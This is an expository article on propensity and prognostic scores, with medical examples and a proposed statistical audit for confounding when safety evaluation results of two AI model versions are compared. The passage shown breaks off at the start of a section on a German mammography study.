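# Using propensity and prognostic scores to audit confounding in AI safety evaluations

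## Two kinds of background variable and the scores that summarise them

Propensity scores and prognostic scores are statistical tools for studies without randomly assigned treatment. Epidemiologists use them, for example, to compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. The two groups usually differed before treatment, and those differences may explain some or all of the gap in their outcomes. A propensity score summarises the background variables that predict who gets the treatment, and a prognostic score summarises those that predict how someone would fare without it. Safety comparisons of AI models have a similar problem when the tests differed in more than the model, because test conditions can act as background variables.

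### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians give each unit under study (a patient, say) two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. T is 1 if the patient was treated and 0 if not. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because researchers see only Y(1) for a treated patient and only Y(0) for an untreated one. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, therefore described estimating effects as a missing-data problem. They also assumed that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, which can fail when units compete for resources. Researchers can hope to estimate an average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the mean.

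An invented hospital shows how a plain comparison goes wrong. It has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of pneumonia. Without a certain drug, 40% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild ones recover, and the drug adds ten percentage points in both groups. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Of the treated patients 58% then recover, against 72% of the untreated, so a drug that helps both groups appears to do harm. The observed difference splits exactly into two parts:

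E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

The left side is −14 points, which is the sum of the effect on the treated (+10) and the bracket (−24). The bracket is the bias. It is −24 because 48% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, compared with 72% of the untreated patients. Severity causes this bias by influencing both the doctors' choice and the recovery, so it is a confounder. It is also a baseline covariate, meaning a variable fixed before the treatment and unaffected by it.

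Comparing severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild gives the right answer, ten points in both comparisons. For this to work in general, two conditions have to hold. Ignorability requires that, among units with the same covariates X, treatment assignment is independent of the potential outcomes. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that units with any given covariates could have received either treatment, that is, 0 < P(T=1 | X) < 1. If the doctors had given the drug to every severe patient, there would be no untreated severe patients to compare them with. Rosenbaum and Rubin call the two conditions together strongly ignorable treatment assignment. In a properly run randomised trial, the experimenter knows that both hold. In an observational study, the data can reveal a lack of overlap but cannot establish ignorability, which depends on variables that may not have been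 recorded.

### What each score balances

With one covariate, comparing like with like is easy. With forty, hardly any two patients agree on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that it is enough to compare patients who agree on a single number, the propensity score:

e(X) = P(T=1 | X)

In the hospital, the propensity score is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. Suppose that in a larger hospital, some old patients with mild symptoms and some young patients with bad ones all have a score of 0.3. Doctors treat 30% of each group, so the mix of old and young is the same among the treated and untreated patients at that score, apart from chance. More generally, the covariates X are independent of treatment T given the score e(X). Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that the propensity score is the coarsest summary of the covariates with this balancing property, and that strong ignorability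 given X implies strong ignorability given e(X). Under that condition, the difference between the treated and untreated means at each value of the score is an unbiased estimate of the effect at that value. An analyst can use this by matching pairs on the score, grouping units into bands of similar score, or putting the score into a regression.

*The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008) introduced the second score a quarter of a century later, this time summarising the covariates by how they predict the outcome. A prognostic score is any function Ψ(X) such that Y(0) is independent of X given Ψ(X). Once the score is known, the covariates add nothing to a prediction of how the unit would do untreated. Most researchers use the expected untreated outcome, E[Y(0) | X], which satisfies the definition when the outcome follows a generalised linear model, such as ordinary or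 logistic regression. In the invented hospital, this score is 0.4 for severe cases and 0.8 for mild ones.

Treated and untreated patients with the same prognostic score can still have different covariates, but those differences do not help predict the untreated outcome. If there is no unmeasured confounding, and both groups are present at each value of the score, the untreated patients' outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. This identifies the effect on the treated. Estimating the effect on a whole population also requires a forecast of the treated outcome, Y(1), so *Where to weight?* (2026), which estimates such effects from complex surveys, uses a separate prognostic score for each arm.

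The leftover differences are easy to find in real data. *Machine learning methods for propensity and disease risk score estimation* matched patients on a disease risk score, the epidemiologist's version of the prognostic score, and checked each covariate by its absolute standardised mean difference. This is the absolute gap between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. Under every method of estimating the score, some covariates still differed by more than 0.1. The definition of a prognostic score permits such gaps, but a badly fitted score would leave them too, and it is hard to tell which has happened from the list of covariates alone.

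The propensity score has the practical advantage that an analyst can check directly whether it has balanced the recorded covariates. Nobody can fully check prognostic balance, because Y(0) is missing for every treated unit. Hansen proposed using the two scores together, and according to *Practical recommendations on double score matching for estimating causal effects* (Zhang et al., 2022), Leacy and Stuart were the first to test the combination by simulation. Matching on both scores can give a consistent estimate (one that converges on the truth as the sample grows) if at least one of the two models is right, a property called double robustness.

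### Four kinds of covariate

The case for adjusting for a covariate depends on whether it predicts the treatment, the outcome, both or neither. In the hospital example, severity predicts both, so it is a confounder. Whether the local pharmacy stocks the drug influences who gets it but affects recovery only through the drug, so it is an instrument if it is also unrelated to any unmeasured confounder. A smoking habit that doctors ignore when prescribing would predict only the outcome, and a patient's locker number would predict neither.

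| Covariate | Predicts assignment | Predicts untreated outcome | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Removes the bias it caused |
| Instrument | Yes | No | Less precision; can enlarge bias from an unmeasured confounder |
| Outcome-only | No | Yes | More precision, same bias |
| Neither | No | No | No gain, and sometimes worse matches |

Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006), in *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, simulated the kinds of variable in the first three rows. Their data contained one confounder, one variable related only to the outcome and one related only to assignment. The true effect was 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, so treatment multiplied the rate of events by about 1.65. They generated 1,000 data sets of 500 subjects each and tried every combination of the three variables in the propensity model.

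With no adjustment, the average estimate was too high by 0.594, more than the effect itself. Adjusting for the confounder alone brought the bias to practically zero, with a variance of 0.032. Adding the outcome-only variable left the bias unchanged and cut the variance to 0.022. Adding the assignment-only variable instead raised the variance to 0.044, yet that model predicted treatment much better. Its c statistic, the chance that a treated subject scores above an untreated one, was 0.82, against 0.67 without that variable. How well a propensity model predicts assignment is therefore a poor guide to how well it will estimate the effect.

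Adjusting for the outcome-only variable, smoking, helps because it corrects for chance differences between the groups. Over many repetitions of a study, smokers are equally common on average among treated and untreated patients, so smoking causes no bias. But in any single study one group will happen to contain more smokers, which pushes the estimate up or down. AHRQ's *Covariate Selection*, a chapter of guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends including such risk factors for this reason.

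Instruments are more troublesome, because adjusting for them can increase the bias from an unmeasured confounder. When Brookhart and colleagues adjusted for the assignment-only variable in their simulation and left out the confounder, as an analyst who had never measured it would, the bias rose from 0.594 to 0.734. The average estimate of the effect on the event rate went from roughly a threefold increase to a 3.4-fold one, when the true figure was 1.65.

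A small calculation shows why adjusting for an instrument can increase bias. Let the dose of a treatment be the sum of three independent parts, an instrument Z, an unmeasured confounder U and noise, each with a variance of 1. Let the outcome be the true effect times the dose, plus U. A regression of outcome on dose attributes part of U's effect to the dose. U supplies one third of the variance of the dose, so the estimate is too high by 1/3. If we hold Z fixed, the dose varies only through U and noise, so U supplies half of the remaining variance and the error grows to 1/2. The variation from Z was unrelated to U and so reduced the bias, but adjusting for Z removes it.

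This arithmetic is for a linear model, but *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) extends the result well beyond it. When the instrument and the hidden confounder are both yes-or-no variables, the adjusted estimate is at least as far from the truth as the unadjusted one if each variable makes treatment more likely, the confounder also raises the outcome, and the two do not interact in their influence on treatment. Amplification can also occur when they do interact, and by the paper's count it arises in more than half of the possible settings, though not in all of them. If every confounder has been measured, there is no bias to amplify, and adjusting for an instrument only reduces precision.

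The advice to leave instruments out is hard to follow. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) points out that an instrument has all the statistical properties people usually associate with a confounder, and some variables fall between the two. In an example from *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), a covariate strongly tied to treatment and weakly tied to the outcome was a real confounder. Adjusting for it blocked a confounding path but increased the bias by about 65%, because another confounder remained unmeasured.

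A prognostic model also doesn't cleanly separate instruments from confounders. If patients go untreated even though their local pharmacy stocks the drug, this suggests that they were less ill in ways nobody recorded. Among untreated patients, stocking will therefore be associated with better recovery even though it has no effect on recovery, and a model fitted to those patients will give it some weight. Ding and colleagues describe this association as collider bias.

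Some statisticians have preferred to adjust for every variable recorded before treatment, because a randomised experiment would balance all of them. Ding and colleagues quote Rosenbaum's view that there is "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate". The argument is persuasive when the list of confounders is nearly complete. Otherwise, the choice of which variables to adjust for depends on subject knowledge about why units got their treatment, which can rarely be learned from the data alone.

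### Fitting the scores

Analysts seldom know either score, so they have to estimate both. They usually estimate the propensity score with a logistic regression of treatment on the covariates, using every unit in the study. They can refit the regression as often as they like to improve balance because, as Rubin (2001) stressed, the propensity score is a function of the covariates only. Since they do this without seeing outcomes, they cannot steer the analysis towards a preferred answer, even unwittingly.

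Unlike the propensity score, the prognostic score must be estimated from untreated outcomes, so analysts fit the model on untreated units alone and then apply it to all units. This creates two problems. First, the scores for treated units are extrapolations, reliable only to the extent that treated units resemble untreated ones. Second, if the same untreated units later serve as the comparison group, the model will have fitted some of their random noise. Their scores then track their outcomes too closely, while the scores of treated units do not, which can bias a comparison based on those scores.

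Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies*, dealt with the noise by spending some of the data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the propensity model on the whole data set.
2. Set aside some untreated units as a pilot set.
3. Fit the prognostic model on the pilot set only, then discard those units.
4. Match the remaining treated and untreated units on both scores.

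The choice of pilot units also matters. In one version, the analyst finds the two untreated units most similar to each treated unit across all covariates, then randomly assigns one of the two to the pilot set. The analyst therefore fits the prognostic model to units that resemble the treated ones, which limits extrapolation and leaves each treated unit a good match for the analysis.

Aikens and colleagues tested the pilot design on simulated studies of 2,000 units, about 100 of them treated, with ten covariates of which only two mattered. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times. With one match per treated unit, the standard deviation of the estimates was 6 to 20% lower than under propensity score matching, even though the pilot design discards some untreated units. The advantage was greatest where the two scores were nearly uncorrelated, because the propensity score then carries little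 information about outcomes. When the scores were strongly correlated, matching on all ten covariates at once gave by far the largest bias, because the eight irrelevant covariates counted as much as the two relevant ones. Raising the number of covariates to fifty increased the bias further. The pilot design's advantage depends on having many untreated units, here 19 for each treated one, and a study with few would lose too much by discarding some.

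### Prognostic balance as a gauge of bias

Aikens and colleagues also derived a formula that ties the prognostic score directly to bias. Suppose the untreated outcome equals the prognostic score plus independent noise, and the treatment adds the same amount to everyone. Match each treated unit i to an untreated unit j by any method whatever. The bias of the average difference within pairs is then

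Bias = E[Ψ(Xᵢ) − Ψ(Xⱼ)]

which is the average gap in prognostic score between a treated unit and its match. An imbalance in locker numbers contributes nothing to this quantity, and an imbalance in severity contributes in proportion to its influence on recovery. An ordinary balance table gives the two equal prominence.

Stuart, Lee and Leacy (2013), in *Prognostic score-based balance measures can be a useful diagnostic*, tested whether balance on prognostic scores correlates with bias in the estimated treatment effect. They simulated realistic datasets, some with only continuous covariates and some with both continuous and binary ones, and estimated the effect using three propensity score methods, namely weighting, grouping into subclasses, and full matching. Because they had created the data, they knew the true effect and could calculate the bias of each estimate. They then correlated that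 bias with a range of common balance measures. The standardised difference in prognostic scores had the highest correlation overall, though the average standardised difference over all covariates and the average t-statistic also correlated highly with bias. Misspecifying the prognostic model generally had little effect on the prognostic measure's performance.

That last finding means the measure can be used on real data, where no one knows the correct model. The cutoff for an acceptable difference is a convention. R-universe's *Assessing Balance*, a guide to matching software, recommends a standardised difference below 0.1 for most covariates and below 0.05 for those that matter to prognosis.

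### The assignment-control plot

An analyst who has both scores can make a scatter plot of the units' propensity scores against their prognostic scores. Aikens and Baiocchi (2021) developed this display in *Assignment-Control Plots* and named it after its axes. "Assignment" refers to the route into treatment and "control" to the outcome under the control condition.

They demonstrated its use on three simulated data sets. One covariate, X₁, determines the chance of treatment. The prognostic score is ρX₁ + √(1 − ρ²)X₂, where X₂ is a second covariate unrelated to treatment. Changing ρ changes how strongly the two scores are correlated but doesn't affect who gets treated. Histograms of the propensity score are therefore the same in all three data sets, and an analyst who followed the common practice of checking only those histograms would see no difference between the data sets.

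In the first data set, the scores are unrelated, so treated and untreated units have similar prospects and a plain comparison of the groups can be unbiased. In the second, the units with the worst prognosis are the least likely to get the treatment, so a plain comparison makes the treatment look better than it is. In the third, as in the pneumonia example, the units with the worst prognosis are the most likely to get the treatment, which makes it look worse than it is. The slope of the scatter plot therefore shows the likely direction of the bias before anyone has estimated an effect.

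Some patterns matter even though they have no overall slope. Doctors may reserve a treatment for patients of middling prognosis, thinking the healthiest do not need it and the sickest could not tolerate it. The plot then forms an arch, and the correlation coefficient can be near zero even though the two scores are related. A single covariate with a strong influence on the outcome can also split the points into two bands, which may call for matching within each band or even for two separate studies. If hardly any of the units with the worst prognosis are treated, no method can estimate the effect on them with much confidence.

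Aikens and Baiocchi then applied the plot to real records of coronary artery bypass surgery. They asked whether women were less likely to die within 30 days when their primary surgeon was also a woman. They took 382,688 operations on female patients from US Medicare claims for 1998 to 2016 and dropped those missing the outcome or the surgeon's gender, which left 301,438. A woman was the primary surgeon in 6,944 of these, or 2.3%. They fitted the propensity model on all the remaining operations. They set aside 5% of the controls (14,726 operations) to fit the prognostic model, a logistic lasso, which is a form of regression that drops weak predictors.

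The propensity scores of the two groups overlapped substantially, but comparing the covariates one by one showed that operations by female surgeons tended to be in later years and on older patients. Year is a plausible confounder, since deaths after bypass surgery became much rarer over the period. Even so, the propensity and prognostic scores showed little correlation on the assignment-control plot. Aikens and Baiocchi found this encouraging because it is consistent with the idea that female surgeons do not systematically receive either the sickest or the healthiest patients.

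The inference is reasonable but not strong. Fewer than 5% of patients die within 30 days of the operation, and Aikens and Baiocchi acknowledge that so rare an outcome is difficult to predict. Scores from a prognostic model that predicts poorly will correlate weakly with nearly everything, even a propensity score that is closely related to the true prognosis. A flat cloud is therefore reassuring only if the prognostic model has some ability to predict outcomes. To protect privacy, Aikens and Baiocchi also added noise to patients' ages and years of surgery, and shuffled several other covariates among patients with the same outcome and exposure. They offered the study to illustrate the plot, not to answer the medical question.

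### When a confounder is missing from both scores

A more serious weakness is that both scores include only recorded variables. To show the consequence, Aikens and Baiocchi added to their simulation an unmeasured variable U that raises both the chance of treatment and the untreated outcome. They then matched treated units to untreated ones using score formulas that were correct except that they omitted U. On the plot the analyst would draw, the matched units lie close together and the matching looks excellent.

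Because the data were simulated, the same pairs could also be plotted on the true axes, which take U into account. Many partners were farther apart on these axes, separated along a diagonal because one member of each pair tended to have both a higher chance of treatment and a higher prognostic score. That member was more often the treated one, so the treatment effect estimated from the matched pairs includes an advantage that came from U. Closer matching on the recorded covariates does not remove this bias, because the analyst has already matched on all of them.

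Variation in treatment that is unrelated to the outcome offsets some of the bias in the comparison, because it occasionally puts the untreated unit at the upper end of the diagonal. An instrument is a measured source of this variation, so matching on it removes that protection.

Analysts who suspect a hidden confounder can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a study's conclusion. In Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis, Γ (gamma) is the factor by which an unrecorded variable might multiply one unit's odds of treatment relative to another unit with the same recorded covariates. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden bias. The analyst raises Γ until the conclusion could no longer stand. If that happens just above 1, a slight hidden imbalance could account for the finding, and if it takes a large value, only a large imbalance could. The method does not estimate how much hidden confounding there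 actually is, but it gives another reason to match on prognosis, because when two matched units would have had nearly the same outcome untreated, it makes little difference which of them a hidden variable causes to be treated.

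## An audit of two model versions, step by step

AI developers usually publish a new model's test results beside those of its predecessor, but they often change the test in between. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces such changes on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it three tools, including a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, up from 5 for Opus 4.5. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. The number of trials affects only how noisy a score is, but changing the tasks, tools or reasoning setting can change the expected score.

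Safety tests can change in the same ways. If a new model looks safer than the old one, propensity and prognostic scores can help an evaluator estimate how much of the improvement came from changes in the test. This audit is a proposal that combines established statistical methods, and nobody has yet shown that it works on AI evaluations.

### The procedure

A version is one specific AI model or release, and a run is one execution of one test item by one version. Evaluation conditions are everything set for a run apart from the version, such as the item, the answer format, the token budget and the scoring method. Measured safety is the share of runs scored as safe under stated conditions, which may differ from how safely the model behaves in use. The audit has six steps:

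1. Name the unit, the versions and the outcome. The unit is a run. The older version, A, stands in for no treatment (T = 0) and the newer one, B, for treatment (T = 1). The outcome Y is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one.
2. List the conditions that were fixed before each run began.
3. Predict the version from those conditions, using all the runs. The predicted chance that a run belongs to B is its propensity score.
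4. Predict safety from the same conditions, using A's runs only, then apply the model to B's runs too. The predicted chance that A would be safe under a run's conditions is that run's prognostic score.
5. Plot each run by its two scores.
6. Report the prognostic gap, which is the mean prognostic score of B's runs minus that of A's. Give it in percentage points, beside the raw difference in measured safety.

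Overfitting is a risk in the fourth step, as it is in medicine, but evaluators can often produce extra runs of A and fit the prognostic model on those. If a test repeats its items, all runs of an item should be used either for fitting or for the comparison. Otherwise the model will partly memorise the items it later has to predict.

No published audit of AI evaluations appears to use both scores, but some papers cover parts of the idea. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the confounder, the choice of model as the treatment and the annotator's rating as the outcome. Its example is a router, a system that passes each query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder prompts to the larger model, that model will look worse than it is. According to the paper, how to adapt sensitivity analysis to language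 model evaluation remains "largely open". *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) also deals with confounded model choice, in usage logs.

The most closely related audit, *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a model reveals about its training data by trying to tell training examples from other examples. Suppose the training examples are books published before 2020 and the others are books published after 2023. Vocabulary alone would separate many of them, so an uncorrected audit would report a leak even from a model that reveals nothing. Cebere and colleagues correct for this with a propensity score (the probability that an example belongs to the training set given its features), but they do not use a prognostic score.

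### Which conditions to list

The second step takes the most judgement. A token budget belongs on the list because the evaluator sets it in advance. The number of tokens the model uses should be left off because it is a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment (here, the model version) can change. If B is safer because it reasons for longer, adjusting for the length of its reasoning would hide a real improvement.

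The scaffold is the software around a model that splits tasks, supplies tools or calls the model repeatedly. The audit could treat it either as one of the conditions or as part of the version. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models across several scaffolds if the question is about the model alone. If the question is about a product that combines a model with a scaffold, the scaffold can count as part of the version being tested.

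This decision can determine the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated how well rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lowest was very uncertain. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), changing only the scaffold raised one Claude Opus model's score from 56% to 84% on the middle level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The effect also varied by model, so a comparison of two models under different scaffolds is, in the paper's words, "close to uninterpretable".

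The propensity scores reveal this problem. If each version ran only in its own scaffold, every run has a score of 0 or 1 and there is no overlap. The prognostic model was fitted without any runs of A in B's scaffold, so its scores for B's runs are unsupported extrapolations. The planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had and Claude 4 lacked creates the same difficulty, as do the settings that differed when two companies tested each other's models. The evaluator should either report that the data do not support an adjusted comparison or run A again under B's conditions, which is often possible because the old model is still available.

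Other conditions are hard to record directly. An evaluator may have no measure of an item's difficulty and use the length of the prompt instead. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) includes a simulation in which four variables caused the confounding but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. Balance on the distorted variables was a poor guide to bias, although balance on the true ones was closely related to it. One method balanced the distorted variables well and still had a large bias. Similarly, two sets of prompts with the same average length may differ considerably in difficulty.

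### Why the gap measures the bias

The bias in a raw comparison is the difference between the groups' average untreated outcomes. Here the untreated outcome, Y(0), is the result A would give. We observe it for A's runs but not for B's, so we use the prognostic score to estimate it for B's.

Let X be the recorded conditions and let Ψ(X) = E[Y(0) | X] be the prognostic score. If no confounder is missing from X, then among runs with the same conditions A's expected result does not depend on which version actually did the run:

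E[Y(0) | X, T=1] = E[Y(0) | X, T=0] = Ψ(X)

Averaging over the conditions that each version met gives E[Y(0) | T=1] = E[Ψ(X) | T=1] for B's runs, and the same for A's with T=0. Substituting both into the formula that split the raw difference in the hospital example gives

E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Ψ(X) | T=1] − E[Ψ(X) | T=0])

The left side is B's measured safety minus A's. The first term on the right is the effect of changing the version under the conditions in which B ran, and the bracket is the prognostic gap. The equation holds if the recorded conditions include every confounder and the prognostic model is right. A must also have run under all the conditions that B met, because otherwise there is no data to check the prognostic model under the conditions A missed.

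Apart from fitting error, the mean prognostic score of A's own runs equals A's measured safety. The audit therefore depends almost entirely on predicting how A would have scored on B's test.

The prognostic gap is in the same units as the result, so a reader can compare a gap of 3 points directly with a claimed improvement of 10. An ordinary table of imbalances does not include this figure. *Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* warns that balance checks alone can fail to show how much balance a study needs.

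### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs each of versions A and B. The items are either multiple-choice or open-ended, and half the items in each format are hard. Open-ended items make up 20% of A's runs and 80% of B's. All the numbers are invented.

| Items | A's runs | B's runs | Propensity score | Prognostic score (A's safe rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, easy | 400 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
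| Multiple-choice, hard | 400 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Open-ended, easy | 100 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Open-ended, hard | 100 | 400 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Version A is safe in 60% of multiple-choice runs and 80% of open-ended ones, so its measured safety is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64%. If B behaves exactly like A, it scores 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76% and appears 12 points safer. This gap is the 0.6 difference in the share of open-ended items multiplied by the 20-point effect of format. An experiment with six models, described later, measured the size of such format effects.

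Now suppose that B is 5 points less safe than A on every kind of item. B then scores 71% and still appears 7 points safer than A. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the false improvement would pass a conventional significance test. The audit predicts that A would have scored 76% on B's mix of items, which gives a prognostic gap of 12 points. Subtracting this gap from the 7-point raw difference gives the true effect of −5 points.

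On the assignment-control plot, the runs fall on four points. The open-ended points lie to the right of the multiple-choice ones, and each is higher than the multiple-choice point of the same difficulty. The correlation between the scores is about 0.55. The upward slope means that B more often got the conditions under which A is safe, so the raw comparison favours B. Difficulty affects safety by 30 points, more than format does, but it does not bias the comparison because both versions had the same share of hard items.

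We can also use the plot to check the propensity model. As Aikens and Baiocchi point out, units with the same true propensity score have the same chance of treatment, whatever their prognostic score. Here, four fifths of the runs at a propensity score of 0.8 should belong to B among both easy and hard items, and they do. If B's runs at that score were concentrated among the easy items, the propensity model would be misspecified.

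### A condition that predicts only the version

Not every technical detail in the evaluation logs belongs in both the propensity model and the prognostic model. Suppose the company moved its tests to a new server endpoint, the address to which the software sends its requests, at about the time B came out. The new endpoint handled 10% of A's runs and 90% of B's. These proportions were the same for every kind of item, and the endpoint has no effect on safety.

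Adding the endpoint to the propensity model makes the model much better at predicting the version. For open-ended runs on the new endpoint, the score rises from 0.80 to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

Adding the endpoint to the propensity model lowers the score for multiple-choice runs on the old endpoint from 0.20 to 0.03. On the new endpoint, there are 720 open-ended runs of B and only 20 of A to compare them with. The prognostic gap is still 12 points, because the endpoint does not help predict whether A is safe. Adjusting for the endpoint therefore reduces overlap without removing any bias.

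If the evaluator estimates A's safe rate separately for each combination of format and difficulty, the predicted 76% has a standard error of about 2 points. Splitting the runs by endpoint as well makes the prediction much less precise. The standard error rises to about 6 points, which is larger than the real difference between the versions.

In a standard balance table, the endpoint would nevertheless rank as the worst problem in the data, because its shares in the two groups differ by 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for format. An evaluator should leave the endpoint out only with a good reason to think it harmless, for instance that both addresses serve the same model with the same settings. If the new endpoint also added a safety filter, it would be a confounder and would have to stay in, unless the filter was part of version B.

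### Which version to use as the reference

The audit estimates how A would have done on B's test. An evaluator could instead estimate how B would have done on A's test by fitting the prediction model to B's runs. When B is 5 points worse on everything, both approaches give a gap of 12 points. The gaps can differ if the versions respond differently to the conditions.

Suppose instead that B is safe in 80% of multiple-choice runs and 60% of open-ended ones, the reverse of A's rates. Both versions then score 64% on their own tests, so the raw difference is zero. With A as the reference, the gap is +12 points and B is 12 points less safe than A, but with B as the reference, the gap is −12 points and B is 12 points safer. Both answers are correct, because B is less safe than A on the mostly open-ended items B was tested on and safer on the mostly multiple-choice items A was tested on.

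Economists call this kind of split an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and use it to study, for example, pay gaps between men and women. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the choice of reference group reverses the conclusion. The paper compares in-hospital deaths among male and female intensive care patients in 139 subsets of the data. With linear regression, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 subsets, and the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of them. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, at least one component changed sign in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in 19.

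In one subset, admission measurements appeared to raise men's mortality relative to women's by 2.1 points when women were the reference. With men as the reference, they appeared to lower it by 0.7 points, though that figure was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and an audit of two model versions should do the same. If the two gaps differ widely, a single figure for the new version's effect is misleading, and separate results for each format would be more informative.

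### Conditions nobody recorded

If the evaluator in the invented example had not recorded the format, the audit would have failed without any sign of it. Difficulty, the only other condition, is perfectly balanced, so the estimated gap would have been zero and the evaluator would have credited B with a 7-point improvement.

Even a careful evaluator cannot observe every condition of a test. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) used a language model as a judge and, on every call in its main experiments, checked an identifying fingerprint that the provider returned with the answer. It warns that where a provider returns no fingerprint, the model could change without notice while its name stays the same. If the provider updated the judge in this way between the tests of A and B, the scoring method changed without any record in the logs.

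Sensitivity analysis asks how much damage such a condition could do. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, start from a regression of the outcome on the treatment and the recorded covariates. They describe the bias from an omitted variable as its "impact times its imbalance". In the invented example, the impact of format is 20 points and its imbalance is 0.6. Nobody knows these two numbers for a hidden condition, so Cinelli and Hazlett rewrite the formula in terms of the variation it would have to explain:

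|bias| = √( R²_Y × R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ) × s_Y / s_T

Here R²_T is the hidden condition's partial R-squared with the version, which is the share it explains of the variation in version that the recorded conditions leave unexplained. R²_Y is its partial R-squared with the outcome, after accounting for the version and the recorded conditions. The evaluator can calculate s_Y and s_T, the residual standard deviations of the outcome and the version, from the data.

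In a comparison with equal numbers of runs per version, where the recorded conditions do not predict the version at all, s_T is 0.5. If s_Y is 0.45 and both partial R-squareds are 0.1, the square root is √(0.01 / 0.9) = 0.105, and multiplying it by 0.45 / 0.5 gives a bias of 0.095, or about 9.5 points. A yes-or-no condition of this strength might be present in 66% of B's runs and 34% of A's and change the safe rate by 30 points. An evaluator can ask whether a condition this strong could have gone unrecorded.

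Running the calculation in reverse gives Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, which is the partial R-squared that a hidden condition would need with both the version and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. In the invented example, with format and difficulty recorded, the value is about 4.5% for the 5-point deterioration, so a fairly modest hidden condition could account for the whole finding. More runs under the same conditions would not help, because they reduce random error but not bias.

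By the formula, adjusting for the endpoint also increases the bias that a hidden condition of a given strength could cause. With format and difficulty recorded, s_T is 0.4, and a hidden condition with both partial R-squareds at 0.1 could cause a bias of 11.5 points. Adding the endpoint to the regression lowers s_T to about 0.27, and a condition with the same two values could then cause a bias of nearly 17 points.

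An evaluator can use recorded conditions to judge how strong a hidden one might be, for example by arguing that no unrecorded condition is as closely tied to the version as format is. In *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn against copying the recorded condition's R-squared into the formula, because this can seriously understate the bias. In the invented example, format explains 36% of the variation in version. A hidden condition just as strong, but unrelated to format, would explain 36 of the remaining 64 points, so its partial R-squared would be 0.56, not 0.36. Cinelli and colleagues also show that the formula covers several hidden conditions acting together, if the evaluator enters the most that the whole group could explain.

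The formula is for linear regression, which summarises the effect of the version in a single number, although *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that later work has extended the formula to fully nonparametric settings. The analysis is also complicated because evaluators tend to launch runs in batches, using the same settings for every run in a batch. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the method to treatments assigned to whole groups, and uses the variation in group averages. Much of the randomness of single runs cancels out in an average, so a hidden setting that explains 1% of the variation among runs may explain far more of the variation among batch averages.

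The most dangerous hidden conditions are those that changed when the version did. R²_Y can contribute at most a factor of 1 to the formula, but the bias can grow very large as R²_T approaches 1. Suppose the judge was updated almost exactly between the two tests, so that R²_T is 0.9, and R²_Y is only 0.01. With the same standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.5, the bias would be 27 points. The small R²_Y doesn't rule out a large bias, because a judge that hardly varies within either version's runs can explain little of the variation there, however harsh or lenient it is. An evaluator who kept A's answers can address this by rescoring them alongside B's, with the same judge on the same day.

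## Radiologists who chose when to use an AI system

PRAIM, a study of breast screening in Germany, is a good first case for the audit because its radiologists decided for each examination whether to use an AI system, with no randomisation. Some of them decided after seeing part of the system's output. The study compared screening with and without the AI in 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found more cancers with the AI and recalled about as many women for further tests.

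### How an examination entered the AI group

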